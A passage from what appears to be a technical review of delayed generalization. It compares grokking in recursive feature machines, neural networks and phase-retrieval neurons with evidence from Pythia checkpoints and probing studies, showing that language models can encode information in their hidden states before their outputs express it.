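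This is good evidence that output scale controls the delay in quite different networks. But we cannot tell from the loss curves for the digits and the transformer whether the features stay the same while test error is high.

### A kernel machine that groks

In *Emergence in non-neural models*, Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues (2024) report that recursive feature machines (RFMs) also grok, although they have no weights trained by gradient descent. They trained RFMs on addition, subtraction, multiplication and division modulo 61, setting the feature matrix M to the square root of the AGOP at each update. With no penalty (λ = 0), the training error is zero from the first iteration.

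With the quadratic kernel (xᵀMx′)², test accuracy stayed near zero and test loss stayed flat for the first 8 of 30 iterations. The loss on the correct output was also flat, so averaging over the 61 outputs did not hide an improvement there. Accuracy then rose sharply to 100%. In a similar run modulo 59, test loss began to improve around iteration 10, and accuracy reached 100% a few iterations later.

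The first fit fails because M is the identity, so x·x′ only counts the positions where two pairs have the same number. A held-out pair is therefore similar only to training pairs that share one of its numbers in the same position, and none of those can have the same sum.

The final M contains a 61 × 61 block C that links the first number of one pair to the second number of another. This block is circulant, meaning that it is constant along its diagonals, which wrap around at the edges. The entry in row i and column j is then some function c(i − j), and the block adds

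c(b − a′) + c(b′ − a)

to the similarity of the pairs (a, b) and (a′, b′). If the two pairs have the same sum, b − a′ equals b′ − a, so both terms are the same number. For example, (3, 5) and (7, 1) both add up to 8, and both terms are c(−2). For (3, 5) and (7, 2), the terms are c(−2) and c(−1). If the values of c vary around zero, the square of the total is on average about twice as large for pairs with equal sums.

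Mallinar and colleagues followed two measures during training:

- Circulant deviation is the variation along the diagonals of C, divided by the sum of its squared entries. It is 0 for a circulant block and about 0.98 for a block of independent random numbers with mean zero.
- AGOP alignment is the cosine similarity between the current AGOP and the final one, with each matrix treated as a long list of numbers. It ends at 1 by definition.

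Both measures improved gradually while test accuracy and test loss were flat. Circulant deviation fell almost linearly over the first 10 iterations and ended close to 0.

Two-layer networks trained on half of the pairs behaved similarly. For 5 to 10 epochs, both measures improved while the test loss did not. AGOP alignment rose from the start in all four tasks, but for addition and subtraction, circulant deviation began to improve only after a delay.

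Mallinar and colleagues conclude that a switch from lazy to rich training cannot be the general explanation of grokking, because an RFM's features change from the first update. This does show that grokking does not require a lazy phase. It does not contradict the experiments with α, because Kumar and colleagues claim only that grokking can arise from such a switch, and an RFM has no output scale that could keep its kernel fixed. The network results are more relevant to the disagreement, but they depend on a delay of a few epochs and on measures that give partly conflicting results.

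Progress inside an RFM also differs from silent alignment, where enlarging the output would be enough to make the predictions good. An RFM refits its kernel at every iteration, so flat test accuracy means that the current, partly circulant features do not yet help this kernel predict. These features are still nearer to a solution and contain something usable, since the RFM grokked sooner when Mallinar and colleagues forced the blocks to be exactly circulant at each iteration.

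As the share of pairs used for training grew, final test accuracy rose fairly sharply when the share reached around 25%, but test loss improved gradually. Progress that is hidden across training iterations is therefore visible across training set sizes, at least in the loss.

The angle to a central subspace would not detect any of this. Modular arithmetic can be written as a multi-index model with four relevant directions, but the circulant matrices that RFMs and networks learn do not have low rank.

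### Symmetric training sets

A feature matrix can also become highly structured without any gain in accuracy. Tomàs, Mallinar and Belkin (2026), in *Breaking Data Symmetry is Needed For Generalization in Feature Learning Kernels*, trained RFMs on every pair modulo 61 except the 61 pairs of the form (a, a). Test accuracy was 0%, even though the training set contained more than 98% of all pairs. When they moved one randomly chosen training pair to the test set, accuracy rose to 98% for a Gaussian kernel. A quadratic kernel needed more moves, reaching 62% after 100 and 91% after 200.

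In the original training set, every pair (a, b) appears with its mirror image (b, a), which has the same sum. The RFM learns only this symmetry. The only clear stripes in its final feature matrix represent leaving a pair unchanged or swapping its two numbers. Swapping does not help with (a, a), which is its own mirror image. Removing a single pair breaks the symmetry because its mirror image remains without a partner. When Tomàs and colleagues moved pairs together with their mirror images, test accuracy stayed near zero however many they moved.

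They then reversed the experiment by starting an RFM from the feature matrix that encodes swapping and training it on a random half of the pairs modulo 29. Because of these initial features, the RFM correctly predicted exactly those held-out pairs whose mirror image was in the training set.

The RFM can still generalize from a symmetric training set. With a different initial feature matrix, it reached 100% accuracy on the same kind of held-out pairs. Tomàs and colleagues do not prove these patterns, and other kernels may behave differently.

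### Corrupted labels

*K-Inverse-RFM*, a master's thesis (Pasternak, 2025), compared RFMs with networks when some training labels are wrong. On modular arithmetic, networks kept their test accuracy above 80% as the share of wrong labels rose to 32%, at which point RFMs were 68 percentage points less accurate.

To locate the problem, Pasternak gave an ordinary Laplace kernel the first-layer features of a trained network. This combination did better than both the RFM and the network itself. Random circulant features also did much better than the RFM. The wrong labels therefore mainly damage the RFM's ability to find features. A modified RFM, which transforms the labels before each fit, closed an average of 64% of the gap.

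During 850 epochs of training with 32% of the labels wrong, the network's test accuracy eventually fell as it overfitted, while the test accuracy of a kernel fitted to its first-layer features kept rising. For a ReLU network, the kernel was at times ahead by as much as 30 percentage points. Part of this gap may exist because the kernel is a more flexible readout than the network's remaining layers, but that would not explain why the representation kept improving while the network's predictions got worse.

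### Hard directions in phase retrieval

Features do not always improve before test error falls. In *Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Montanari and Wang (2026) study multi-index targets with Gaussian inputs and distinguish easy from hard directions. A single relevant direction is easy if the average of T(y)·x points along it for some function T of the label y, and hard otherwise. With several relevant directions, T may also use the projections of the input x onto the others.

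In the running example, the linear term makes u easy. In phase retrieval, the target is y = (u·x)², and u is hard because u·x and −u·x give the same label. A target can have both easy and hard directions. For example, if h(z₁, z₂) stays the same when we swap z₁ and z₂, their sum is typically an easy direction and their difference a hard one.

Montanari and Wang let the dimension d grow while n/d, the number of examples per dimension, stays fixed. They prove that after any fixed number of gradient steps, the overlap between a network's weights and the hard directions goes to zero as d grows. Meanwhile, the network overfits its training labels.

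The next stage of training depends on the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss with respect to the weights. If an eigenvector of the Hessian has a negative eigenvalue, the loss curves downwards along it, and gradient descent moves along it at an exponentially growing rate. For a single neuron, the Hessian is the average of g·xxᵀ over the training set, where g depends on the label and the neuron's current response. This resembles the average of y·xxᵀ, which recovers quadratic targets directly.

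When the number of examples per dimension, n/d, is above a threshold, the Hessian develops an isolated negative eigenvalue whose eigenvector points partly along the hard direction. Below the threshold, no eigenvector at the lower end of the spectrum is informative about that direction. The neuron's overlap with the hard direction starts at about 1/√d, which is 0.014 for d = 5,000, and must grow about 35-fold to reach 0.5. Because the overlap grows exponentially, the delay is proportional to log d. It also lengthens as n/d falls toward the threshold.

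For phase retrieval, the best algorithm needs 0.5 examples per dimension to find a direction that overlaps with u, and no method can succeed with fewer. A single neuron with the smooth activation GeLU needs about 6.0. For d = 5,000, the best algorithm needs 2,500 examples and the neuron needs about 30,000. The neuron needs more because training does not choose the best weights g. With another activation function, it needed about 3.6 examples per dimension.

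Early training raises the predicted threshold for the GeLU neuron from 4.35 examples per dimension at the start to 5.85 after ten steps. With 5 examples per dimension, the Hessian would therefore contain information about u at first, then lose it as the neuron overfits.

Montanari and Wang prove the result about the Hessian, but its link to later training is a hypothesis, which their simulations support. In 60 runs per setting, with d between 1,000 and 4,000, the success rate rose from near zero to near one at around 6 examples per dimension.

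Montanari and Wang illustrate grokking with a single run at d = 5,000 and 17.5 examples per dimension. The training loss fell first, while the test loss stayed near its initial value and the neuron remained almost perpendicular to u. At around step 80, the neuron turned towards u. They place this turn and the closing of the gap between training and test loss in the same phase, so the run shows no sign of a period in which the neuron is aligned with u but its predictions are still poor.

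This model leaves little room for the representation to change before test accuracy rises, because the neuron's output weight is fixed and any turn towards u affects the predictions at once. The representation could still lead briefly because the target is quadratic. If the neuron's overlap with u is q, the best function of its projection captures a fraction q⁴ of the target's variance, which is 6% at q = 0.5 and 66% at q = 0.9.

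The Hessian's eigenvector is already informative before the test loss falls. At 17.5 examples per dimension, the theory predicts that this eigenvector overlaps with u while the neuron does not. The curvature of the training loss therefore contains information about u before the neuron's own feature does.

This target is the same as the one Kumar and colleagues used, apart from scale, and in both studies alignment increases late, as test error falls. In modular arithmetic, the features of RFMs start to change immediately. Whether the representation improves during the delay therefore depends on the task and the learner, and grokking curves alone cannot show whether it does.

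### Measuring progress with hindsight

Mallinar and colleagues acknowledge that their measures are "a posteriori". AGOP alignment requires the finished model, and circulant deviation requires knowing that the solution is circulant. For multiplication, even the finished matrix has no obvious pattern until one reorders its rows and columns by powers of 2 modulo 61, which reveals the stripes. Row 3, for example, moves to position 6 because 2⁶ = 64 = 3 modulo 61.

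One can object that any process gets closer to its final state, so a measure of closeness to that state may have nothing to do with generalization. Barak and colleagues made a similar point about exhaustive search.

We cannot predict from circulant deviation or AGOP alignment whether a run will generalize, as the symmetric training set of Tomàs and colleagues shows. The set contains all pairs except those of the form (a, a), so adding 1 to both numbers in every pair leaves it unchanged and only permutes the labels. An RFM that starts from the identity therefore has exactly circulant blocks from its first update onwards. Its circulant deviation is 0 throughout and its AGOP alignment ends at 1, yet its test accuracy is 0%.

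The best reply is an experiment in which Mallinar and colleagues built circulant blocks from random numbers, used them to transform the inputs, and trained an ordinary Gaussian kernel, which does not learn features. This kernel generalized better than the RFM that had to learn its features. Neural networks trained on 17.5% of the pairs also reached 100% test accuracy within several hundred epochs on the transformed inputs, but not within 3,000 epochs on the original ones. Because the random blocks were not derived from a trained model, the experiment shows that generic circulant structure helps generalization and does not merely accompany it.

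Another, weaker reply is that the definition of AGOP alignment fixes where the curve ends but not its path. Alignment could have stayed flat until test accuracy rose, so its early rise is a real observation about when the features changed, even if nobody could have used it to predict the outcome.

A measure that does not refer to the finished solution would avoid the objection. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) proposes the local learning coefficient (LLC), λ. As ε goes to zero, the volume of weight settings with a loss within ε of the minimum shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ. For example, λ = 1 if the loss is w₁² + w₂², but λ = 1/2 if the loss is w₁² and w₂ has no effect, because many more settings are then close to the minimum loss.

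Singular learning theory is a Bayesian theory of models with such redundant weights. In this theory, if two solutions fit n training examples equally well, the one with lower λ is more probable. If their values of λ differ by 1, it is about n times as probable. Cullen and colleagues therefore describe grokking as a move from a memorizing solution with a higher LLC to a generalizing solution with a lower one.

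This account is compatible with a switch from lazy to rich training, and Cullen and colleagues derive separate formulas for the two regimes. Unlike the lazy-to-rich account, it also makes a prediction about the two solutions themselves. The theory predicts which solution is preferred but not when training will reach it. In their experiments with two-layer networks on modular addition, the LLC estimated from training data tracked the onset of generalization, which does not establish that the representation changes first.

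## Language models in pretraining: information encoded before it is expressed

A language model in pretraining is trained on most of its text only once or a few times, so researchers look for a different delay from the one in grokking. They measure how long after the model's internal state encodes information its output expresses that information. This delay can be clear early in training, though on some tasks the internal encoding and the output improve together.

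### Hidden states, readouts and checkpoints

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. Its layers turn the text so far into a list of numbers, the hidden state h. The readout is a matrix with one row w for each token in the vocabulary, and the score (logit) of token v is

ℓᵥ = h·wᵥ

The token with the highest score is the model's top prediction. Training adjusts the readout along with all the other weights. Developers often save checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at different training steps. Most of the studies below use Pythia, a family of open models with public checkpoints from step 0 to step 143,000.

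The model favours "are" over "is" exactly when h·d is positive, where h is the hidden state and d is the readout row for "are" minus the row for "is". If h = (1, 2) and d = (1, −1), then h·d = −1 and the model favours "is". If a later readout has d = (0, 1), the same hidden state gives h·d = 2 and the model favours "are".

An improvement in the output can therefore come from the hidden state, the readout or both. If they change by Δh and Δd, h·d changes by

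Δh·d + h·Δd + Δh·Δd

Suppose h also moves to (3, 2) in the example. The three terms are then 2, 3 and −2, and h·d rises from −1 to 2. Either change alone would have produced "are", so we cannot tell from the output which one was responsible.

A linear probe learns its own direction from labelled examples, so it can tell singular from plural subjects even if d does not yet point along the direction that separates them.

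### Subject number in Pythia

He and colleagues tested this on subject–verb agreement. Their simplest set contains 320 prompts such as "The keys to the cabinet", where the verb must agree with the first noun. At each of 32 checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B, they fitted a probe to predict from the hidden state whether the subject is singular or plural. By step 512, about 0.4% of the way through training, the probe was close to 100% accurate, while the model's choice between the two verb forms was still at chance.

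A second type of linear probe gave similar results on more varied prompts:

| Model | Example prompt | Probe, step 512 | Output, step 512 | Output, step 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.9B | The keys to the cabinet | 93% | 50% | 100% |
| 6.9B | The judge by the street | 95% | 49% | 90% |
| 1B | The keys to the cabinet | 97% | 50% | 100% |
| 1B | The author that admires the senators | 100% | 22% | 55% |
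| 6.9B | Katherine can't help (herself or himself) | 63% | 48% | 90% |

The last row is an exception. The probe for the pronoun's gender reached only 85% by step 2,000, so here the hidden state and the output improved together.

Several controls support the result for agreement. Prompts that shared a noun were kept in the same part of the data, so the probe was tested on nouns it had not seen in training. Probes given only the prompt's tokens, or random numbers instead of the hidden state, stayed near chance. On the simple prompts, a probe of the untrained 6.9B model reached 60%.

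In another task, the prompt is "Lisa and Jane went to the store. Jane waited. Lisa gave the ring to" and the answer is "Jane". A probe could decode the answer from the untrained model with 93% accuracy, so the early gap on this task is not evidence of learning.

He and colleagues also decoded the hidden states with readouts from other intermediate checkpoints. None of these readouts beat chance on the agreement prompts when applied to hidden states from step 512. The readout from step 2,000 gives the right verb for the simple prompts with hidden states from step 2,000, but not with those from step 512. The hidden states must therefore have changed between these steps, so a slow readout cannot be the whole explanation.

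On the first two kinds of prompt in the table, the output had already improved by step 1,000, the next checkpoint in this comparison, so it began to catch up with the probe within 488 steps, or about 0.3% of training. Some gaps last much longer. For prompts such as "The author that admires the senators", the final 6.9B model chooses the right verb form only 75% of the time, although the probe is 100% accurate.

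These scores compare only two tokens, and in that last case the correct verb was never the most likely token in the whole vocabulary. The experiments show when a model starts to rank one word above another, which can be well before it would write that word.

### When the readout changes

He and colleagues tracked the readout itself by describing each token's row at 32 checkpoints as a sum of a few shared directions, then measuring how fast these directions grew, shrank and rotated. In Pythia models of three sizes, several kinds of change coincided most strongly between steps 512 and 1,600 (0.4–1.1% of the way through training). Unrelated changes would rarely coincide this strongly by chance (p = 0.005 for two of the models and 0.04 for the third). In OLMo-2-7B, which has a different design and training recipe, the changes coincided most strongly 1–3% of the way through the main training phase,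 but chance could explain this (p = 0.12).

The readout's rows also become organized by meaning at about this time. For each of 35 categories, such as nouns for animals, a probe predicted from a token's row whether the token belonged to that category. In Pythia-160M, the probes' median accuracy rose from 50% before training to 87% at the end, and all 35 categories were decodable by step 1,000.

At step 1,000, Pythia-1B's readout produces the wrong verb after "The keys to the cabinet", but the final checkpoint's readout produces the right one from the same hidden state. Across all 320 simple agreement prompts, applying the final readout to the step-1,000 hidden states raised accuracy from 80.0% to 92.5%.

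This gain is hard to interpret because directions in the hidden states may not correspond between the two checkpoints. Rotating all hidden states and readout rows together leaves every score unchanged, so training could rotate both without affecting any prediction. When He and colleagues rotated the final readout to match the step-1,000 readout as closely as possible, accuracy fell to 56.6%. The swap is therefore only weak evidence that the step-1,000 readout was simply a less developed version of the final one.

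Next-token prediction gives better evidence of a lagging readout. On Wikipedia text in nine languages, replacing Pythia-1B's step-256 readout with its step-1,000 readout, while keeping the step-256 hidden states, lowered the loss by 1.50 nats, making the correct token about 4.5 times as likely on average. Later readouts still did best after rotation. But only 2% of the tokens were English, the main language of Pythia's training data. On English alone, the best swap lowered the loss by only 0.05 nats, and the step-1,000 readout made predictions worse.

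### Training the readout faster

He and colleagues also varied the readout's learning rate. They trained three models with 31 million weights on 10 billion tokens, using the same initial weights and data order. The readout's learning rate was a quarter of its normal value in one run, normal in another and four times normal in the third. Here the probe had to decode which of four frequency classes the next token belonged to, instead of a grammatical property.

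Early in training, the gap between probe and output was largest with the slow readout and smallest with the fast one. The gap closed by step 1,024 in the normal and fast runs and by step 2,048 in the slow run. At step 128, the fast run's loss was 1.20 nats below the normal run's, but all the runs' final losses were within 0.06 nats of each other.

This is causal evidence that the readout's learning rate affects when information reaches the output, but it rests on one run per setting. The readout makes up about 42% of the weights in these small models, compared with about 10% in Pythia-1B, so its learning rate may matter less in larger models. Raising the readout's learning rate also changes the gradients that reach the other layers, so the hidden states differed between runs as well.

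### Bindings that the output gets wrong

Unlike a grammatical rule, a binding, such as a link between a name and a task, holds only in the current prompt. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) give a model a list of new pairs of names and tasks, followed by distracting tokens and a question about one of the names. With six pairs, picking a task from the list at random is right 17% of the time.

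Across the public checkpoints of Pythia-1.4B, probe accuracy rose from 26% to 97%, while output accuracy reached only 61%. On the examples the final model got wrong, the probe identified the correct task 95% of the time.

However, the two curves showed no detectable difference in when they began to rise. The output's estimated lag was about 15% in training steps, with an interval that included zero. Probe accuracy was also already above the baseline at the first checkpoint, so it is unknown when it began to rise. The evidence supports a gap that widens during training, but it does not show that the representation appears first.

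The 95% figure does not imply that the readout discards the right answer. Ravulapalli and Chadha give a counterexample in which the correct class Z is 0 or 1 with equal probability, the hidden state is Z itself, and the readout gives class 0 a score of 0 and class 1 a score of Z − 2.

| Correct class | Score of class 0 | Score of class 1 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

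The model always outputs class 0, so it is wrong whenever the correct class is 1. A probe of the hidden state identifies the correct class in all of these cases. But the scores also determine the correct class, since the second score is −1 when the correct class is 1 and −2 when it is 0. The model therefore goes wrong only in how it turns the scores into a choice, and adding 1.5 to the second score would make every output correct.

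The remaining uncertainty about Z is zero bits given either the hidden state or the scores, and one bit given the output alone. If we compare only a probe with the output, we cannot tell whether the information was lost between the state and the scores or between the scores and the output. Testing the first step requires comparing a decoder of the hidden state with a decoder of the scores.

Ravulapalli and Chadha made this comparison on Pythia-1.4B with 25 possible answers. They detected no advantage for the hidden state on the final checkpoint's 193 errors. The hidden-state decoder was right 14.0% of the time and the score decoder 18.1%, and their log losses were almost the same.

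This is weak evidence that the scores keep all the information, because both decoders did about as well as guessing among the six tasks in the prompt. They had only 20 training examples per answer and were tested on reworded prompts. The much more accurate probes read the layer where decoding works best. By the end of training, accuracy at that layer was about 32 percentage points higher than at the last layer, so much of the gap between probe and output may arise before the readout.

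### Repairing errors with the probe

Steering is another way to test whether decodable information can affect the output. Ravulapalli and Chadha shift the hidden state at an earlier layer away from the model's answer and towards the answer the probe decodes, then run the remaining layers as usual. The method does not use the correct answer, and it changes nothing when the probe and the model give the same answer.

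In Pythia-1.4B, the share of errors that steering repaired rose from 1.9% at an early checkpoint to 66.8% at the end of training. Steering in a wrong direction of the same length repaired 7.7% of errors at the final checkpoint. Steering can also spoil correct answers, and at step 8,000 it lowered overall accuracy from 25.5% to 23.8%. At the final checkpoint, it raised accuracy from 32.3% to 75.3%.

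The growth in repairs could mean that the later layers had become more responsive to steering or that the probe had become more accurate. To investigate, Ravulapalli and Chadha also steered towards the correct answer:

| Step | Errors | Repaired, correct answer | Repaired, probe's answer | Repaired, random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 324 | 9 | 3 | 5 |
| 8,000 | 298 | 239 | 56 | 12 |
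| 143,000 | 271 | 241 | 174 | 21 |

By step 8,000, the later layers could already produce the right output for 80% of the model's 298 errors if the shift pointed the right way. Steering toward the probe's answer repaired only 56. When the probe's answer is correct, the two kinds of steering are identical, so the probe can have been right on at most 115 of the errors, the 56 it repaired plus the 59 that steering toward the correct answer did not repair. At the end of training, steering toward the probe's answer repaired 174 of 271 errors. Unless wrong answers often led to repairs by accident, the probe had become considerably more accurate on the model's errors.

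Ravulapalli and Chadha caution that such totals cannot fully separate the two explanations. In Pythia-6.9B, repairs with the correct answer also rose after step 8,000, from 98 of 214 errors to 159 of 182, so responsiveness probably mattered more there.

### The gradient of the loss

In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) apply the AGOP to language models, computing it from the gradients of the next-token loss with respect to a layer's activations. They measure how much of the gradients' squared length lies along the directions that a probe uses for a concept, compared with random directions, and subtract the same measure for a probe trained on random labels. A high value means that small changes along the concept's directions affect the loss unusually strongly.

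For subject–verb agreement in Pythia-410M, the probe improved fastest around step 297, the new measure first peaked around step 357, and the model's choice of grammatical sentences improved fastest around step 1,414. The checkpoints are too far apart to separate the first two events, but the improvement in the model's choices came about two checkpoints later. This gap may be smaller than it looks. The last word before the verb is enough to predict the verb's number with 85% accuracy, and the probe reached 93% only after roughly 1,000 steps, so some of its early improvement may reflect this shortcut.

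The measure peaked before the probe's fastest improvement for 11 of 12 concepts in Pythia-410M and 9 of 12 in Pythia-1B. This order depends on how the event is defined. When Wang and colleagues instead used the step at which the measure had accumulated half of its total, that step came first for only 4 of the 12 concepts in each model, at about the same time for 5, and later for 3.

### Hard and easy tasks

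In *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers*, Billa (2026) trained small transformers of six sizes on eight tasks, including copying, sorting and addition. At the last checkpoint before a model reached 50% accuracy, probes could typically predict 75–95% of the answer tokens.

These figures overstate the gap, because the probe's score counts single tokens while the model's score counts only complete answers. If a model gets each token of a three-token answer right with probability 0.8, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right 51% of the time. For addition and multiplication, this difference in scoring could account for most of the gap. It explains less in some cases of copying, where the smallest model got no complete answers right but the probe predicted 81% of the tokens.

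Billa also tracked the effective number of dimensions that the hidden states occupy, which collapsed within the first 1,000 steps and then recovered. Accuracy rose during the collapse on easy tasks, but only after the recovery on hard ones. Pythia-2.8B followed the hard-task pattern on a logical deduction test. The recovery was complete by step 1,000, but accuracy reached 24% only around step 50,000.

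The collapse is a poor warning sign, though, because it always happens early and so would precede any later change. The smaller Pythia-410M went through the same collapse and recovery on the deduction test, but its accuracy peaked at 28% and then fell to 4%.

None of these studies tests whether a language model is in the kernel regime, either by comparing the model with its linearized version or by checking whether its NTK stays constant. Their results suggest that language models are not in this regime, because hidden activations barely change there, while Billa found that the effective dimension of Pythia's hidden states fell by 50–90% early in training. The theorem of Zhu and colleagues concerns a fixed kernel, so it does not predict or explain the gaps in language models.

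### When the representation improves later

Whether the representation comes first can depend on how one measures it. Gomezjurado Gonzalez (2026), in *The Long Delay to Arithmetic Generalization*, trained a transformer to map even numbers n to n/2 and odd numbers n to 3n + 1. Its encoder reads the digits of the input, and its decoder writes the result. Trained on 1,000 numbers, the model generalized around step 44,000.

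A probe for the leading digit of the result was already 94% accurate at step 2,000. But probes reached 85% on an untrained encoder and 61% on the raw digits, so training the encoder had added only 9 percentage points. For simpler properties, such as the remainder after division by 16, probes on the untrained encoder and on the raw digits were both 100% accurate.

A stricter test freezes the encoder at different steps and briefly trains a new decoder on it:

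| Encoder from step | Accuracy with a new decoder |
|---|---|
| 2,000 | 30% |
| 10,000 | 33% |
| 50,000 | 60% |
| 100,000 | 82% |
| 500,000 | 94% |

By this measure, the encoder improved little early in the delay, and more than half of its improvement came after the model had generalized. The test used a single run, but it shows how a probe can make the encoder look ahead of the model's predictions early on, even though that lead appears much smaller when a decoder has to produce the whole answer.

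Experiments that change the representation are more informative about cause than the order of two curves. Howe (2026), in *Structure-Specific Representational Priors Causally Control the Grokking Delay*, trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 97 with an extra loss term that pulls the hidden states of certain pairs together. The grouping of the pairs varied between runs:

| Grouping | Runs that generalized |
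|---|---|
| Same sum | 22 of 30 |
| Same difference | 14 of 15 |
| Random groups | 0 of 20 |
| No extra term | 10 of 10 |

Computing differences requires the same periodic features as computing sums, which may be why this grouping did no obvious harm. Random groups can only be memorized, and they prevented generalization within the 50,000 epochs allowed.

Howe concludes that the delay in grokking is the time it takes to form the right structure. The evidence that an unsuitable structure can block generalization is stronger than the evidence that a suitable one speeds it up. Grouping by sum produced the fastest run, at 2,000 epochs instead of 5,500 from the same start, but more of its runs failed than in ordinary training. Howe reports that structure formed before generalization in all 95 runs, though only 51 generalized.

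*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) describes small transformers trained on sequences of two statements, each linking a subject to an attribute. In most sequences both attributes are correct, and in the rest both are random. The models quickly memorized the correct attributes, so they could give correct answers before a linear probe could determine from their hidden states whether the first statement was true.

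The late encoding is still useful because, if the first statement is false, the second attribute is random too, and the model can lower its loss by being less confident about it. Ravfogel and colleagues calculate that, with a very large number of possible attributes, this saves at most one bit per sequence, a maximum reached when half of the sequences are true. In their main experiments 99% were true, which reduces the saving to about 0.08 bits. This small saving may be one reason the encoding develops slowly. The model also has to learn the correct attributes before it can recognize a false one, so on this task the encoding depends on knowledge that the output already expresses.

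## What a recoverable representation shows about a trained model

A probe can read the subject's number from Pythia's hidden states before the model chooses the right verb, and the AGOP recovers u from a kernel fit that still predicts badly. It is tempting to say in both cases that the model has learned something its accuracy does not yet show. That conclusion needs four premises:

- Recovery: someone can recover the property from the model better than the recovery method could manage on its own.
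- Origin: training put the property there.
- Use: the model's own computation depends on it.
- Behaviour: it will show in the model's outputs after a little more training.

A model can satisfy some of these and not others, and how many of them matter depends on what "learned" means.

### Three senses of "learned"

A property may be expressed in a model's output or available to a probe of its internal state. In other cases, it may be recoverable only by further analysis of the model, such as differentiating it at many inputs or inspecting its weights.

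| Case | Property | Sense |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-6.9B, step 2,000 | Singular or plural subject | Expressed |
| Pythia-6.9B, step 512 | Singular or plural subject | Available |
| Pythia-1.4B's errors at the end of training | Which task belongs to a name | Available |
| KRR with 1,000 examples | The direction u | Recoverable by analysis |
| Parity network halfway through training | The relevant coordinates | Recoverable by analysis |
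| RFM before it groks | Circulant structure | Recoverable by analysis |

The silently aligned linear network is a borderline case because its output already points along u but is 5,000 times too small to affect the test error. The informative Hessian eigenvector in phase retrieval fits none of the three senses, because it describes the training loss, which depends on the data as well as the predictor.

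KRR fixes its features before training, and a linear probe can recover v·x from them for every direction v, so probing them reveals nothing about u. The slope of the fitted function identifies u, but only when averaged over many inputs. The fit's output is close to u·x, so it captures the linear term, but it doesn't show that the unlearned fourth-degree term depends on the same direction. The fit would be much the same if the target were z₁ + He₄(z₂)/√24, whose fourth-degree term depends on a different direction.

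### Recovery: the probe or the model?

A probe is itself a trained model. If the hidden states identify each word, a flexible probe can memorize that "dog" is a noun, whether or not the language model represents nouns as a class.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this with random labels. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag out of 45, kept that tag wherever the word appeared, and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. The random tags have no linguistic meaning, so a probe can only get them right by memorizing them. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on this control task. These are the results for parts of speech in the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018:

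| Probe | Parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The probes are almost equally accurate, but the largest one could have reached most of its score by memorizing. Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. ELMo's second layer gave slightly lower accuracy (96.6%) than the first but higher selectivity (31.4), perhaps because the first layer makes it easier to tell which word is present.

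*Probing via Prompting* (2022) objects that the hidden states also contribute to the control task, since they contain the word identities needed to memorize the tags. Its probe, which prompts the language model, scored 74% on random tags. It would be the least selective probe in the comparison by Hewitt and Liang's measure, although the paper's other experiments suggested otherwise.

The objection limits what a low selectivity score means, but a high score is still informative. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, takes low selectivity to mean that we cannot tell what the probe exploited, not that the property is absent. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes instead counting the bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who has the hidden states. A probe that memorizes needs more bits, and the method does not require tuning the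 probe's size.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict which hidden states from a model's written-out reasoning will produce the right answer when transplanted into another run. Earlier states succeed more often, so the most likely shortcut for a probe is to recognize a state's position. The paper's control shuffles the labels among states at the same position, so that only position helps predict them. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat their controls, by an average of 0.28 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

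### Origin: did training put it there?

A random network already preserves much of its input, so a selective probe may be detecting information that was there before training. The usual check is to probe the untrained network. Pythia-6.9B's probe for the subject's number passes this check, with accuracy rising from 60% before training to almost 100%, but the probe for the prompts about Lisa and Jane fails it.

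The corresponding check for the kernel fit is to shuffle the labels and refit. With 1,000 examples, the top eigenvector of the AGOP then becomes an essentially random direction, close to 90 degrees from u instead of about 18. The direction therefore comes from the labels and not from the kernel.

However, comparing a probe with an untrained baseline can miss real learning, because the probe's accuracy may not rise even when training replaces an accidental encoding with one that later layers can use. If the baseline is already high, a harder test is needed, such as the new decoder used to show how much the encoder had improved in the transformer trained to compute n/2 or 3n + 1.

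For factual knowledge, one can also check the training text. Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026) did this in *LUMOS* with OLMo 2, whose training data are public. They compared questions about facts in that data with questions about events after March 2025, which the models could not have seen. Across three model sizes, a linear probe of the hidden states scored 71–83% on the seen facts and 51–64% on the unseen ones.

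This supports the view that the probe detects something the model learned in training, but the gap between seen and unseen questions is probably too large. To avoid contamination, Ye and colleagues kept only unseen questions that all three models got wrong in every one of 11 attempts, but they did not filter the seen questions this way. The two sets also differ in subject matter, since the unseen questions are about current events.

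### Use: does the model's computation depend on it?

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested this by deleting a property and checking what the model could no longer do. They trained a linear probe on the hidden states of BERT, a language model that predicts words from the text on both sides. They deleted the directions the probe used, and repeated both steps on what remained until no linear probe did better than always guessing the most common label. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions.

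| Deleted property | Probe accuracy | Word prediction before | After deletion | After random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 94.0% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Coarse part of speech | 92.3% | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |

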